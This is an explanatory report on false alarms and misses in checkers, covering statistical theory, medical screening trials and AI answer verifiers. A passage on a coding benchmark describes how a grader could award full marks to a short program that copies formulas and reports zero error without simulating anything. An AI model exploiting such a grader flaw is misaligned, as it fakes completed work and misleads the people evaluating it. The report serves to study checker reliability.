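# False positives and false negatives when checking that a system is free of flaws

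## Two kinds of error, and why removing only one of them is easy

A checker is any person, test, program or model that looks for flaws, flagging some things and passing others. Radiologists check X-ray images, inspectors check welds, bug-finding programs check source code, and some AI models check the answers of other AI models. A checker can make two kinds of error. A false positive, or false alarm, occurs when it flags something that has no flaw. A false negative, or miss, occurs when it passes something that has one. The problem is older than modern statistics. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, recall Laplace's question of how many votes a court of judges should need to convict a prisoner. If the court requires too few, it will convict innocent people, and if it requires too many, it will acquit guilty ones.

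Anyone can eliminate one of these errors in a minute without skill or equipment, but eliminating both is hard and in many settings impossible.

### Four outcomes and a naming trap

An inspector checks 1,000 welds, of which 100 have cracks. The inspector flags 170 welds, 80 cracked and 90 good, and passes the other 20 cracked welds and 810 good ones. Every weld therefore falls into one of four groups.

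Sensitivity, which many fields call recall, is the share of flawed things that the checker flags. Here it is 80 out of 100, or 80%, so the miss rate is 20%. Specificity is the share of flawless things that the checker passes. Here it is 810 out of 900, or 90%, so the false-alarm rate is 10%. This inspector raises more false alarms (90) than correct alarms (80), even though its false-alarm rate is half its miss rate, because the false-alarm rate is a share of the 900 flawless things and the miss rate is a share of the 100 flawed ones.

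Below, "positive" always means "flagged as flawed", as in medicine, where a positive test is bad news. Research on AI verifiers often uses "positive" to mean "accepted" instead. These verifiers accept or reject an AI model's answers, frequently to decide the model's reward during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a false positive as accepting an incorrect answer and a false negative as rejecting a correct one, and *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) use the terms the same way. A "false positive" in those papers is therefore a false negative here.

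| What happened | Welds in the example | Name here | Name where "positive" means "accepted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, flagged | 80 | true positive | true negative |
| Flawless, flagged | 90 | false positive (false alarm) | false negative |
| Flawed, passed | 20 | false negative (miss) | false positive |
| Flawless, passed | 810 | true negative | true positive |

The swap can reverse how a finding is understood. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that an AI verifier produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A false positive here is a wrong answer that the verifier accepted, so these figures mean 33.6% misses and 16.2% false alarms. A reader with a medical background would take them the other way round and conclude that the verifier raises too many alarms. A simple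 rule-based checker made no misses and 10.4% false alarms on the same problems.

"Recall" and "precision" can also describe correct answers rather than flaws. Gupta and Joshi report an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93 for rule-based checkers of mathematics answers. Recall here is the share of correct answers that the checkers accept, which this report calls specificity, so on average they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. The same checkers have a precision of at least 0.99. Precision normally means the share of flagged items that are flawed (80 out of 170 for the weld inspector), but here it means the share of accepted answers that are correct. You can't calculate the miss rate from that figure unless you also know how many wrong answers the checkers were given.

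### The two trivial checkers

A checker can catch all 100 cracks by flagging all 1,000 welds, or avoid false alarms by flagging none, without inspecting a single weld. Likewise, a disease test can avoid misses by calling every patient ill, or avoid false alarms by calling every patient healthy. Neyman and Pearson show more generally that the chance of a false alarm can be made as low as one likes by shrinking the set of observations that lead to a flag. If that set is empty, the checker never flags anything.

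Both checkers are useless because their verdicts don't depend on the weld being checked, so the owner learns nothing from them. With "flag everything", the owner still has the same 1,000 welds to investigate, and with "flag nothing", 100 cracked welds go into service certified as sound.

The checker that flags nothing is right about 900 of the 1,000 welds, an accuracy of 90%. The real inspector is right about 80 + 810 = 890, or 89%. Overall accuracy therefore ranks the checker that flags nothing above the real inspector, which is a good reason to ask for both error rates separately.

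A checker that flags welds at random is as uninformative as the two trivial checkers. If it flags 30% of the welds, then on average it catches 30% of the cracked ones and raises a false alarm on 30% of the good ones. A checker therefore carries information only if its sensitivity differs from its false-alarm rate, and sensitivity should be the higher of the two. Sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate is called Youden's index. It is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 for the weld inspector and zero for both trivial checkers and every random one. Gupta and Joshi write it as one minus both error rates, which gives the same value whichever way a paper uses the word "positive".

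Serious acceptance rules for checkers limit both kinds of error. NASA guidance on inspecting hardware without damaging it calls for a demonstration, with 95% confidence, that an inspector using a given method detects more than 90% of flaws of a target size. Under the same guidance, the probability of a false call should stay below a limit set for the inspection, and the examples recommend a limit of 1%. An inspector who flagged everything would meet the detection requirement but exceed the false-call limit.

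The trivial checkers have one use, as a baseline. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026), a paper on how AI models can find better solutions to programming problems by generating many candidates, includes a verifier that accepts every candidate. This gives the success rate without filtering, which any real filter has to improve on. The same paper builds artificial verifiers that reject roughly 25%, 50% and 75% of the wrong programs in a calibration set. Those percentages are sensitivities, and a verifier that rejected 75% of all programs at random would also fit the last description. Judging such a verifier therefore also requires knowing the share of correct programs it rejects.

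### One score, two overlapping groups

Most checkers produce a score, such as the height of an ultrasonic echo or a probability from an AI model, and flag the item when the score is above a threshold. Suppose the scores of flawless items follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of flawed items follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. Flawed items score higher on average, but the two distributions overlap, and a score of 1 is equally likely for either kind of item.

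With the threshold at 1, the false-alarm rate, the chance that a flawless item falls above the threshold, is 15.9%. By symmetry, the miss rate, the chance that a flawed item falls below it, is also 15.9%.

Now suppose the owner can tolerate only one miss in a thousand. The threshold has to drop to 3.09 standard deviations below the mean of the flawed group, which is a score of −1.09. That is well below the average score of flawless items, so the checker flags about 86% of them.

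The same miss rate produces far fewer false alarms if the groups lie further apart. If flawed items score around 4 instead of 2, still with standard deviation 1, a miss rate of 0.1% puts the threshold at 0.91. Then 18% of flawless items score above it, which is still a lot of false alarms, but the checker is usable.

| Miss rate demanded | False alarms, means 2 apart | False alarms, means 4 apart |
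|---|---|---|
| 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 4.7% |
| 0.1% | 86% | 18% |

The threshold changes down each column of this table, and each step gives fewer misses but more false alarms. The evidence improves from left to right across each row. One way to get from the middle column to the right-hand one is to average four independent readings of each item, which halves the noise and so doubles the distance between the groups relative to their spread.

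The trade-off is usually drawn as an ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic, a name from radar), which plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each possible threshold. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that nothing is flagged, to the top right, where it is so low that everything is. The lotteries, which flag at random, lie on the straight diagonal between those corners. A checker with real information has a curve that bows above the diagonal, towards the top left corner, where both errors are zero. When the means of the two groups are 2 apart, a threshold midway between them gives a false-alarm rate of 15.9% and a sensitivity of 84.1%. When the means are 4 apart, the midway threshold gives 2.3% and 97.7%.

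Adjusting a threshold slides the checker along its curve, and only a change in the evidence, or in how the checker uses it, moves it to a different curve. This is worth remembering when someone announces that a new setting has cut the misses by a factor of ten. Without the false-alarm rate before and after, there is no way to tell whether the checker got better or just more nervous. (In papers where "positive" means "accepted" the axes change meaning too, and the curve appears mirrored about the other diagonal. Its distance from the lottery line stays the same.)

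### The best rule for given evidence

So far the rule has been to flag high scores, but a rule could flag any set of scores, and we can ask whether a different one would make fewer errors of both kinds. Neyman and Pearson answered this in 1933 with what is now called the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Among all rules with the same false-alarm rate, the one with the fewest misses flags whatever evidence is most typical of flawed items relative to flawless ones.

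The exact form needs two functions. Let *p*₀(*x*) be the probability (or, for continuous scores, the probability density) of seeing evidence *x* from a flawless item, and *p*₁(*x*) the same for a flawed item. The best rule flags an item when

*p*₁(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*) ≥ *c*

where the constant *c* is whatever value gives the chosen false-alarm rate. The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Neyman-Pearson lemma* entry states the same result in the language of testing: for one fully specified hypothesis against another, the likelihood-ratio test is a most powerful test at its significance level. Here significance level means false-alarm rate and power means sensitivity.

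Any rival rule with the same false-alarm rate as the likelihood-ratio rule catches fewer flaws, or at best the same number. Evidence that both rules flag contributes equally to both, so the rules can differ only through evidence that one flags and the other doesn't. The evidence flagged only by the likelihood-ratio rule and the evidence flagged only by the rival must contribute equally to false alarms, since the total rates are equal. But the first adds at least *c* times as much to the rate of caught flaws as to the false-alarm rate, while the second adds less than *c* times as much.

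For the two bells at 0 and 2, the likelihood ratio is *e* to the power (2*x* − 2). This rises steadily with the score, so a plain cut-off on the score is the best rule. The formula also shows how extreme the target of 0.1% misses was. At the threshold of −1.09 the ratio is about 1/65, so the checker has to flag even items whose score is 65 times more typical of a flawless item than of a flawed one.

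When a score is poorly chosen, a better one can reduce misses without adding false alarms, as an example from Neyman and Pearson shows. Five measurements come from a process whose mean is known, and the flaw is that the spread of the process has doubled. The sample can be scored by its average squared distance from the known mean, which is equivalent to using the likelihood ratio, or by its variance around its own mean, which statisticians had probably often used out of habit. With thresholds set to give 1% false alarms, the likelihood-ratio score misses the flaw 42% of the time and the variance misses it 49% of the time. It is therefore worth checking that a test makes full use of its evidence before collecting more, although in this case the gain is modest and most of the misses remain.

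The lemma has two practical limits. It assumes that *p*₀ and *p*₁ are known, but for most real checkers they are not. It also covers only one kind of flaw. If some flaws raise the score and others lower it, the best rule for the first kind flags high scores and the best rule for the second flags low ones, so no single rule is best for both. A checker meant to find any flaw at all has this problem from the start and has to use what Neyman and Pearson call a compromise.

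A test's error rates also describe how it performs over many uses. Neyman and Pearson describe a test as a rule of behaviour that keeps whoever follows it from being wrong too often in the long run, and they say explicitly that it leaves open whether the hypothesis is true in a particular case. If a check misses 1% of cracked welds, it does not follow that a weld that passes has a 1% chance of being cracked.

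Mathematics doesn't determine which error to prefer. Neyman and Pearson leave the balance to the investigator. In Laplace's example of a courtroom, the choice would depend partly on whether the punishment is death or a fine.

### When both errors can be zero

Neyman and Pearson write that the two errors "can rarely be eliminated completely". Both can be eliminated only when the evidence from flawless and flawed items has no values in common, so that a threshold between the two ranges separates them without error.

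Checking the factors of a number can avoid both kinds of error. If someone claims that 8,051 = 83 × 97, the checker multiplies the factors and sees whether the product matches. Every false claim yields a mismatch and no true one does, so the check has no misses and no false alarms, however hard it was to find the factors. Avoiding both errors depends on whether flawed and flawless items look different *to the checker*. A checker that compares only the last digit would pass the false claim 8,051 = 73 × 107, because the actual product, 7,811, also ends in 1. The claim is still clearly false, but this checker ignores the digits that show it.

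When the scores of flawless and flawed items overlap only partly, a checker can eliminate either kind of error and still be useful. Suppose flawless items score evenly between 0 and 10 and flawed ones evenly between 8 and 18. Flagging everything above 10 raises no false alarms but misses a fifth of the flaws. Flagging everything above 8 misses no flaws but raises false alarms on a fifth of the flawless items. Between 8 and 10, the score doesn't help tell the two groups apart, so lowering the threshold to catch more flaws raises false alarms in proportion. If the scores instead follow bell curves, whose tails never end, only the trivial checkers, which flag everything or nothing, bring either error to exactly zero.

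A footnote in Neyman and Pearson's paper describes a lopsided case that is common in the search for flaws. To find out whether a bag contains a black ball, a checker draws a sample. A black ball in the sample settles the question, but a sample without one leaves it open. If one ball in 100 is black, a sample of ten misses it 90% of the time, and the checker can rule out a miss only by looking at every ball. A bug hunter who reports only bugs that visibly crash the program is in much the same position, except that a program usually has far too many possible inputs to try one by one, and for some properties of software no program can give the right verdict in every case.

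## Measuring how often a checker misses flaws and how often it raises false alarms

We could easily work out the weld inspector's error rates because we knew in advance which 100 of the 1,000 welds had cracks. With a real checker, somebody has to find out which items have flaws by some means other than the checker itself. Measuring a real checker's error rates takes five steps.

1. State what counts as a flaw. The PSA test measures a protein in the blood, and doctors treat a high value as a reason to look for prostate cancer. Ankerst, Chi and colleagues (2005), in *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level*, measured the area under its ROC curve, which is 0.5 for a checker that flags at random and 1 for a perfect one. They got 0.68 for detecting any prostate cancer but 0.83 for detecting only the most aggressive grades.
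2. Choose a reference standard, the best available way of finding out whether an item really was flawed. For a weld this could mean cutting it open, and for a suspected cancer it is usually a biopsy. It should be the same for every item, and it will rarely be perfect. *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship* cites a study of cadavers in which a 12-needle biopsy found only 36% to 53% of all prostate cancers, though 80% of the clinically significant ones. If a checker flags a cancer that the biopsy then misses, the tally shows a false alarm.
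3. Collect flawed and flawless cases separately, and enough of each. Sensitivity depends only on the flawed cases, so another 10,000 good welds would tell you nothing more about it.
4. Run the checker blind. It must not have access to the answers, and whoever applies the reference standard should not know the checker's verdict, because a pathologist who knows that the scan looked bad may search the tissue harder. Cases that someone used to tune the checker don't belong in the test either.
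5. Report both rates with intervals. The inspector caught 80 of 100 cracked welds, which at 95% confidence is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 71% to 87%. The specificity, from 810 of 900 good welds, lies between 88% and 92%.

### Why misses are harder to count than false alarms

False alarms are found routinely, because someone investigates each flagged weld. Nobody cuts open the welds that passed, so a missed crack stays unknown until the weld fails, if it ever does. Error rates calculated only from the investigated welds therefore suffer from what statisticians call verification bias. They leave out most of the misses, which makes the estimated sensitivity too high, and most of the correct passes, which makes the estimated specificity too low.

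*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates verification bias with an invented screening program for 500 patients. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of those agree to a biopsy, and the biopsy finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of them have cancer. Using the biopsied patients alone, sensitivity is 50 out of 55, or 91%, and specificity is 35 out of 60, or 58%.

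The usual correction scales each group up to its full size. If 50 of 75 biopsies among the abnormal scans found cancer, biopsying all 100 would have found about 67 cancers. If 5 of 40 biopsies among the normal scans found cancer, biopsying all 400 would have found 50. Sensitivity is then 67 out of 117, or 57%, and specificity is 350 out of 383, or 91%. The corrected figures show that the scan misses many cancers but raises few false alarms, while the uncorrected figures suggested the reverse.

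This correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors also chose some patients with normal scans because of worrying symptoms, the 40 are sicker than the other 360 and the correction overshoots. It is also very unstable, because each cancer found among the 40 counts as ten in the full group. Cronin and Vickers show that the corrected sensitivity would be 77% with two such cancers instead of five, 87% with one, and 100% with none. They cite a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One miss among its 435 participants would have lowered that to 70%.

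For the PSA test, researchers had a rare chance to look behind the passes. Doctors normally recommend a biopsy only when the value is high, but in the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial they recommended one to every man still free of cancer after seven years, whatever his result. About 65% of the men whom Ankerst and colleagues analysed had at least one biopsy. At a cut-off of 4.1 nanograms per millilitre, close to the usual one, the sensitivity was 20.5% and the specificity 93.8%. The test missed four cancers out of five. (Two things soften this. The trial admitted only men whose PSA was low at the start, and roughly four-fifths of the cancers were of the lower grades.)

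Verification bias has been common in published research. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found it in 54% of them. It also occurs outside medicine. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* describes two studies of how well police officers recognise drugged people, in which the researchers ran toxicology tests only on people the officers had already judged to be drugged. Such a study can measure the officers' precision but not how many drugged people they let go.

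### Finding the misses among the passes

One way to count misses is to follow up the items that passed and see which turn out to be flawed. In *Factors Associated With Rates of False-Positive and False-Negative Results From Digital Mammography*, Nelson, O'Meara and colleagues (2016) used screening records of 405,191 American women that registries had linked to later cancer diagnoses. They counted a miss when a woman was diagnosed with breast cancer within 12 months of a mammogram that the radiologist had passed. They report 1.0 to 1.5 misses per 1,000 women, depending on age, compared with 121 false alarms per 1,000 among women in their forties.

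Of the women screened, 2,963 received a cancer diagnosis within the year, about 7.3 per 1,000. The radiologists missed between 14% and 21% of these cancers. Misses were a much smaller share of all women screened, because nearly all of them had no cancer.

Follow-up both overcounts and undercounts misses. A fast-growing cancer that started after the mammogram counts as a miss, although there was nothing to see. A slow-growing one that the radiologist overlooked does not count if it causes no symptoms before the next screening round. Still, cancers that appear between rounds are a standard measure in breast screening, and the MASAI trial of AI-supported mammogram reading used them.

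Sensitivity and specificity will also generally look too high when flagged items get a good reference test and passed items get a weaker one, such as follow-up. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had the reference test, an X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of any later sign of a clot, so a clot that dissolved without symptoms would be counted as a correct pass.

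An owner who can't wait for flaws to surface can audit a random sample of passes instead. The weld inspector passed 830 welds, 20 of them cracked. If the owner cuts open 100 of the 830 at random, each cracked weld she finds represents an estimated 8.3 cracked welds among the 830. She will find 2.4 on average, though finding one or four would be quite ordinary. The true sensitivity is 80%, but she would estimate 91% (8 misses) if she found one and 71% (33 misses) if she found four. Sampling more heavily among passes that scored just below the threshold helps, because misses tend to be concentrated there, as long as she weights the results accordingly and every pass has some chance of selection.

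Audits need large samples when flaws are rare. If one in 1,000 systems that pass the check is flawed, an auditor who examines 300 of them has about a 74% chance of finding no flawed ones.

### Planting flaws, and collecting known ones

When real flaws are rare, testers can plant flaws and count how many the checker misses. Mutation testing does this for software tests. A tool makes small changes in a working program, such as turning a "less than" into a "less than or equal to", runs the tests on each altered copy, and reports the share of copies on which at least one test fails. The tester knows that every copy was changed, so a copy that passes all the tests counts as a miss, unless the change doesn't affect what the program does. The tester has to find and exclude those copies.

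I expect planted flaws to be easier to catch than real ones, because the real flaws still in a product are the ones that earlier checks missed. Suppose programmers make 100 mistakes, 80 easy and 20 hard, and ordinary testing removes 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. That leaves 8 easy and 18 hard. A new checker that catches 95% of easy flaws and 40% of hard ones will catch 84% of planted flaws with the original mix, but only 57% of the flaws that remain. Planted flaws may not have the original mix either, since people can only plant flaws they think of. Historical bugs, such as those on which OpenAI tested an AI code reviewer, are more realistic, but they include only bugs that somebody managed to find.

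For checkers that read reasoning, the planted flaw is a mistake in an argument. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five collections of long worked solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming and other fields, including the constructed language Lojban. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or marked where it went wrong. AI models made some of the errors unprompted and introduced some at the researchers' request, and experts wrote others by hand. Establishing the reference standard still took work, and the annotators judged only 222 of the 319 medical items reliable enough to use.

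The researchers asked the AI models to decide whether a solution was correct or flawed and, if it was flawed, to name the error. They scored the correct-or-flawed decisions with F1, a number between 0 and 1, and treated "correct" as the positive class. In the terms used here, their F1 combines specificity with the share of accepted solutions that are correct, but it doesn't measure the miss rate. To interpret an F1 score, you also need to know what a trivial checker would score, which you can calculate from the number of correct and flawed items in each collection.

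| Collection | Accept everything, F1 | Best model, F1 | Expert, F1 | Best model names the error | Expert names the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.67 | 0.80 | not measured | 69% | not measured |
| Lojban, by sentence | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
| Surgery, by sentence | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

An F1 of 0.80 on the science questions is only 0.13 higher than the 0.67 a checker would get by accepting everything. The expert's low score on the medical questions may reflect disagreement among doctors as much as any superiority of the models, because the expert was a single clinician, while several clinicians had helped settle the reference answers.

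The second task, naming the error, matters because a checker can flag a flawed solution for the wrong reason and still be scored as correct. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but clearly worse at naming the error. The hardest items were arguments that used faulty reasoning to reach the right verdict about a computer program. The best model identified the fault in 40% of them and the human experts in 26%. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, so the scores are now less informative than the gap between the two tasks.

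Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the errors they used are partly artificial and may differ from those of a model that is trying to deceive. Another AI model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, decided whether a named error matched the expert's, so its mistakes also affect the scores.

### How much a run without misses proves

Suppose a checker catches every flaw in a test set. Its measured miss rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent flawed cases is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The largest miss rate still compatible with the clean run, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

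(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *m*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *m*, ln(1 − *m*) is close to −*m*, so *m* ≈ 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

So 300 flawed cases without a miss support the claim that the miss rate is under 1%, and about 3,000 support "under 0.1%". The exact numbers are 299 and 2,995. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models, where the 300 cases are prompts and the event is a harmful answer. The 405,191 mammograms above contained only 2,963 cancers, slightly too few to support "under 0.1%" even if the radiologists had caught every one.

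If the checker misses one flaw, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so showing a miss rate "under 1%" takes roughly 475 cases. The owner cannot repair the checker after a miss, rerun it on the same 300 cases and report no misses, because the repair was based on a result from those cases.

The same rule applies to false alarms. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, describes an evaluator that raised no false alarms on 20 components with nothing to find. The paper reports a false-alarm rate of up to 13.9%, within the 20% tolerance set beforehand, and explicitly does not claim that the evaluator never raises false alarms. Splitting the same data by operating regime gives 0 false alarms out of 54 and an upper limit of 5.4%, but repeated checks of one component are not independent cases, and the paper treats this second figure as only descriptive.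 Similarly, 300 planted flaws made from three templates are not 300 independent cases.

Some reports of zero don't include enough information to calculate a bound. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that "0%" with no denominator or rounding convention need not mean that the count was zero. However large the denominator, the bound applies only to flaws like those in the test set, so testing a checker on three thousand easy planted flaws reveals very little about how often it misses hard real ones.

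### Testing the test

A measured error rate is only as reliable as the program or person that decides what was right, which is also a checker. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which AI coding agents revive scientific software that no longer runs, or rebuild engineering software from a specification. Hidden verifier programs grade the results. While building and auditing the benchmark, the researchers found 28 defects in their own grading materials, and they had first blamed the AI model for all but one of them.

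The verifier rejected correct work in 24 cases, which this report counts as false alarms and the paper calls false negatives. It accepted incorrect work in two cases, which this report counts as misses and the paper calls false positives. The paper's totals leave the remaining two cases unclassified.

Several false alarms came from tolerances that nobody could meet. When the researchers solved each case exactly as the specification told the agents to, the results fell outside four of the tolerances. Other false alarms came to light when independent models failed in the same way. Three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference, which turned out to contain a scale factor that the specification never defined. Such agreement is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove the reference wrong. In another case, four models agreed on a figure that differed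 from the reference, and the reference was right. Running the reference program through the verifier had not exposed such errors, because where that program had also generated the expected answers, the verifier was comparing the program with itself. Liu and colleagues recommend adding test answers worked out by hand.

The 24-to-2 split doesn't show that the verifiers rarely missed anything. These are counts of defects, not error rates, and most of the signals that led to them started from work the verifier had rejected. People look into it when a strong model fails a task but mostly don't when it passes, so the search for the verifier's own flaws is also subject to verification bias.

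The two misses were serious. One verifier counted a task as passed if 90% of its cases were right, so a submission with 12 of 13 circuit designs correct earned full marks even when a mathematical proof had shown the thirteenth to be wrong. The other graded a fluid-dynamics task partly on the error that the submitted program reported for itself. After the researchers renamed one output field, a 134-line program could get full marks by copying the formulas printed in the specification and reporting an error of zero, without simulating any fluid. They withdrew an earlier claim that the task demonstrated real solver-building ability. When they read the code, they found that the three strongest models had written real solvers, but the verifier would have passed those models even if they had not.

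## Setting the threshold: rare flaws, unequal costs and cancer screening

Sensitivity and specificity describe how a checker treats flawed and flawless things. Someone who receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is that the thing is flawed, which also depends on the base rate, the share of all checked things that are flawed. The choice of threshold depends on the base rate too, and on the costs of the two errors.

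### What an alarm and a pass mean when flaws are rare

Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate. Out of *N* things, *Nb* are flawed and the checker flags *Nbs* of them. The other *N*(1 − *b*) are flawless, and it flags *N*(1 − *b*)*f* of those. The probability that a flagged thing is flawed, which is the checker's precision, is the flawed share of everything it flags:

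P(flaw given an alarm) = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The same counting for the things that the checker passes gives

P(flaw given a pass) = *b*(1 − *s*) / (*b*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*))

Both formulas are cases of Bayes' rule, the general rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The rule is easier to use with odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, and a verdict multiplies the odds by a fixed number:

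odds after the verdict = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is *s*/*f* for an alarm and (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*) for a pass. The weld inspector has a sensitivity *s* of 80% and a false-alarm rate *f* of 10%, so the ratios are 8 for an alarm and about 0.22 for a pass. One weld in ten was cracked, so the odds of a crack start at 1 to 9. An alarm raises them to 8 to 9, a probability of 47%, and a pass lowers them to about 1 to 40, or 2.4%.

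The same inspector then moves to a better factory, where only one weld in 1,000 is cracked. Out of 100,000 welds, he flags 80 of the 100 cracked ones and 9,990 of the 99,900 good ones. Fewer than 1% of his alarms are now correct, although he works as well as before.

When flaws are rare, about half of all alarms are false if the false-alarm rate equals the base rate times the sensitivity. If one thing in a million is flawed, even a checker that never misses a flaw needs a false-alarm rate of about one in a million for half its alarms to be correct.

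### A blood test for many cancers

The NHS-Galleri trial is a practical example. Galleri, a blood test made by the American company GRAIL, looks for chemical patterns typical of cancer in fragments of DNA. About 142,000 volunteers aged 50 to 77 took part in England, according to *First papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial* (Gibbs, 2026). All of them gave three blood samples over two years, but the researchers tested the samples of only half and used the other half as a control group.

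NHS-Galleri's *How accurate was the test?* gives a sensitivity of 30.7% and a specificity of 99.55%. Of the people with a positive result, 52.0% had cancer. We can work out the base rate from these three numbers. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.307/0.0045, or about 68. The odds of cancer after a positive result are 52 to 48, or 1.08, so the odds before it must have been 1.08/68, or about 0.016. That is a base rate of roughly 1.6%. At this base rate, 0.92% of tests should come back positive, which is close to the 0.91% reported in the trial.

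| Per 100,000 tests | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 480 | 440 | 920 |
| Negative result | 1,080 | 98,000 | 99,080 |
| Total | 1,560 | 98,440 | 100,000 |

A positive result is strong evidence because it raises the chance of cancer from 1.6% to 52%. Few tests raise it that much in people without symptoms. Still, 48% of positive results are false. The false-alarm rate of 0.45% is easily mistaken for this percentage, but it measures how often people without cancer test positive.

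A negative result lowers the chance of cancer only from about 1.6% to 1.1%, because the test misses more than two cancers for each one it finds. Although 98.9% of negative results are correct, 98.4% of the people tested had no cancer to begin with. The true sensitivity could be somewhat lower than 30.7%, since a cancer that nobody has yet diagnosed doesn't count as a miss.

The same test would mean something different in another group of people:

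| Chance of cancer before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 0.07% |
| 1.6% | 52% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 88% | 7% |

The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in every group. They may not be, because a group with more cancer may also have more advanced cancer, which tends to be easier to detect.

### An accurate alarm that may not help

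The test did not reduce the number of cancers diagnosed late, at stage 3 or 4, so the trial missed its primary endpoint, the main result by which the researchers had planned to judge it. LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026) reports that, for 12 types of cancer chosen in advance, the rate of late-stage diagnoses in the tested group was 1.03 times that in the control group. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 1.14, so the data fit anything from 8% fewer late-stage diagnoses to 14% more.

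Other results were more encouraging. NHS-Galleri reports that stage 4 diagnoses of the 12 cancers fell by 9% in the first round of testing, 22% in the second and 26% in the third. But stage 3 diagnoses rose, especially in the first round, which cancelled the gain. GRAIL (2026) attributes the rise partly to cancers that doctors caught at stage 3 instead of stage 4, and partly to cancers that are still undiagnosed in the control group. GRAIL sells the test, so its explanation deserves some caution. If it is right, late-stage diagnoses in the control group should catch up, and the researchers plan to look again with another 12 months of data.

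A test with 99.55% specificity can still fail to reduce late-stage cancer, because specificity measures only how often people without cancer test negative. High specificity limits the harm of testing but doesn't establish a benefit. An alarm helps a patient only if doctors then find the cancer earlier than they would have otherwise, at a point where treatment works better, and if the cancer would have harmed the patient. The test also misses 69% of cancers, so most patients with cancer get no early alarm.

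Precision has a similar limitation. If the test finds a slow cancer that would never have caused symptoms, the trial counts it as a correct alarm, although the patient may have gained only unnecessary treatment. The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* gives 3,637 cancers in the tested group and 3,400 in the control group. Some or all of the extra 237 may be cancers that will surface later in the control group. Any others may be cancers that would never have surfaced, and nobody yet knows how many there are. The researchers won't know for a few years whether the test reduces deaths.

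American regulators have to decide before then. Vohnoutka reports in *FDA Panel Narrowly Backs Multi-Cancer Blood Test Despite Doubts It Works* that advisers to the Food and Drug Administration voted that the benefits probably outweigh the risks, while conceding that key evidence was missing. Oncologists warned of unnecessary procedures after false alarms and of false reassurance after misses. The shift from 1.6% to 1.1% gives some support to the second warning, because it is too small to justify skipping a colonoscopy on the strength of a negative blood test.

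### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Suppose that the evidence on some item gives a probability *p* that it is flawed. If the owner flags it, she makes an error with probability 1 − *p*, and her expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm). If she passes it, her expected cost is *p* × C(miss). Flagging is cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × C(false alarm) < *p* × C(miss)

which rearranges to

*p* > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

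If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the owner should flag anything with more than a 50% chance of being flawed. If a miss is 10 times as bad, the threshold drops to 1/11, or 9.1%. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 1/1,000, or 0.1%. The same rule applies when an AI code reviewer decides whether a comment is worth a programmer's attention.

C(false alarm) includes everything that follows from flagging a flawless item, including the investigation. C(miss) is only the part of a flaw's harm that a timely alarm would have prevented. A cancer that is equally likely to kill the patient whether doctors find it this year or next adds nothing to C(miss). The missed endpoint therefore matters for choosing the threshold as well as for deciding whether to use the test at all. Until researchers know how much an early Galleri alarm helps, nobody can put a sound figure on C(miss).

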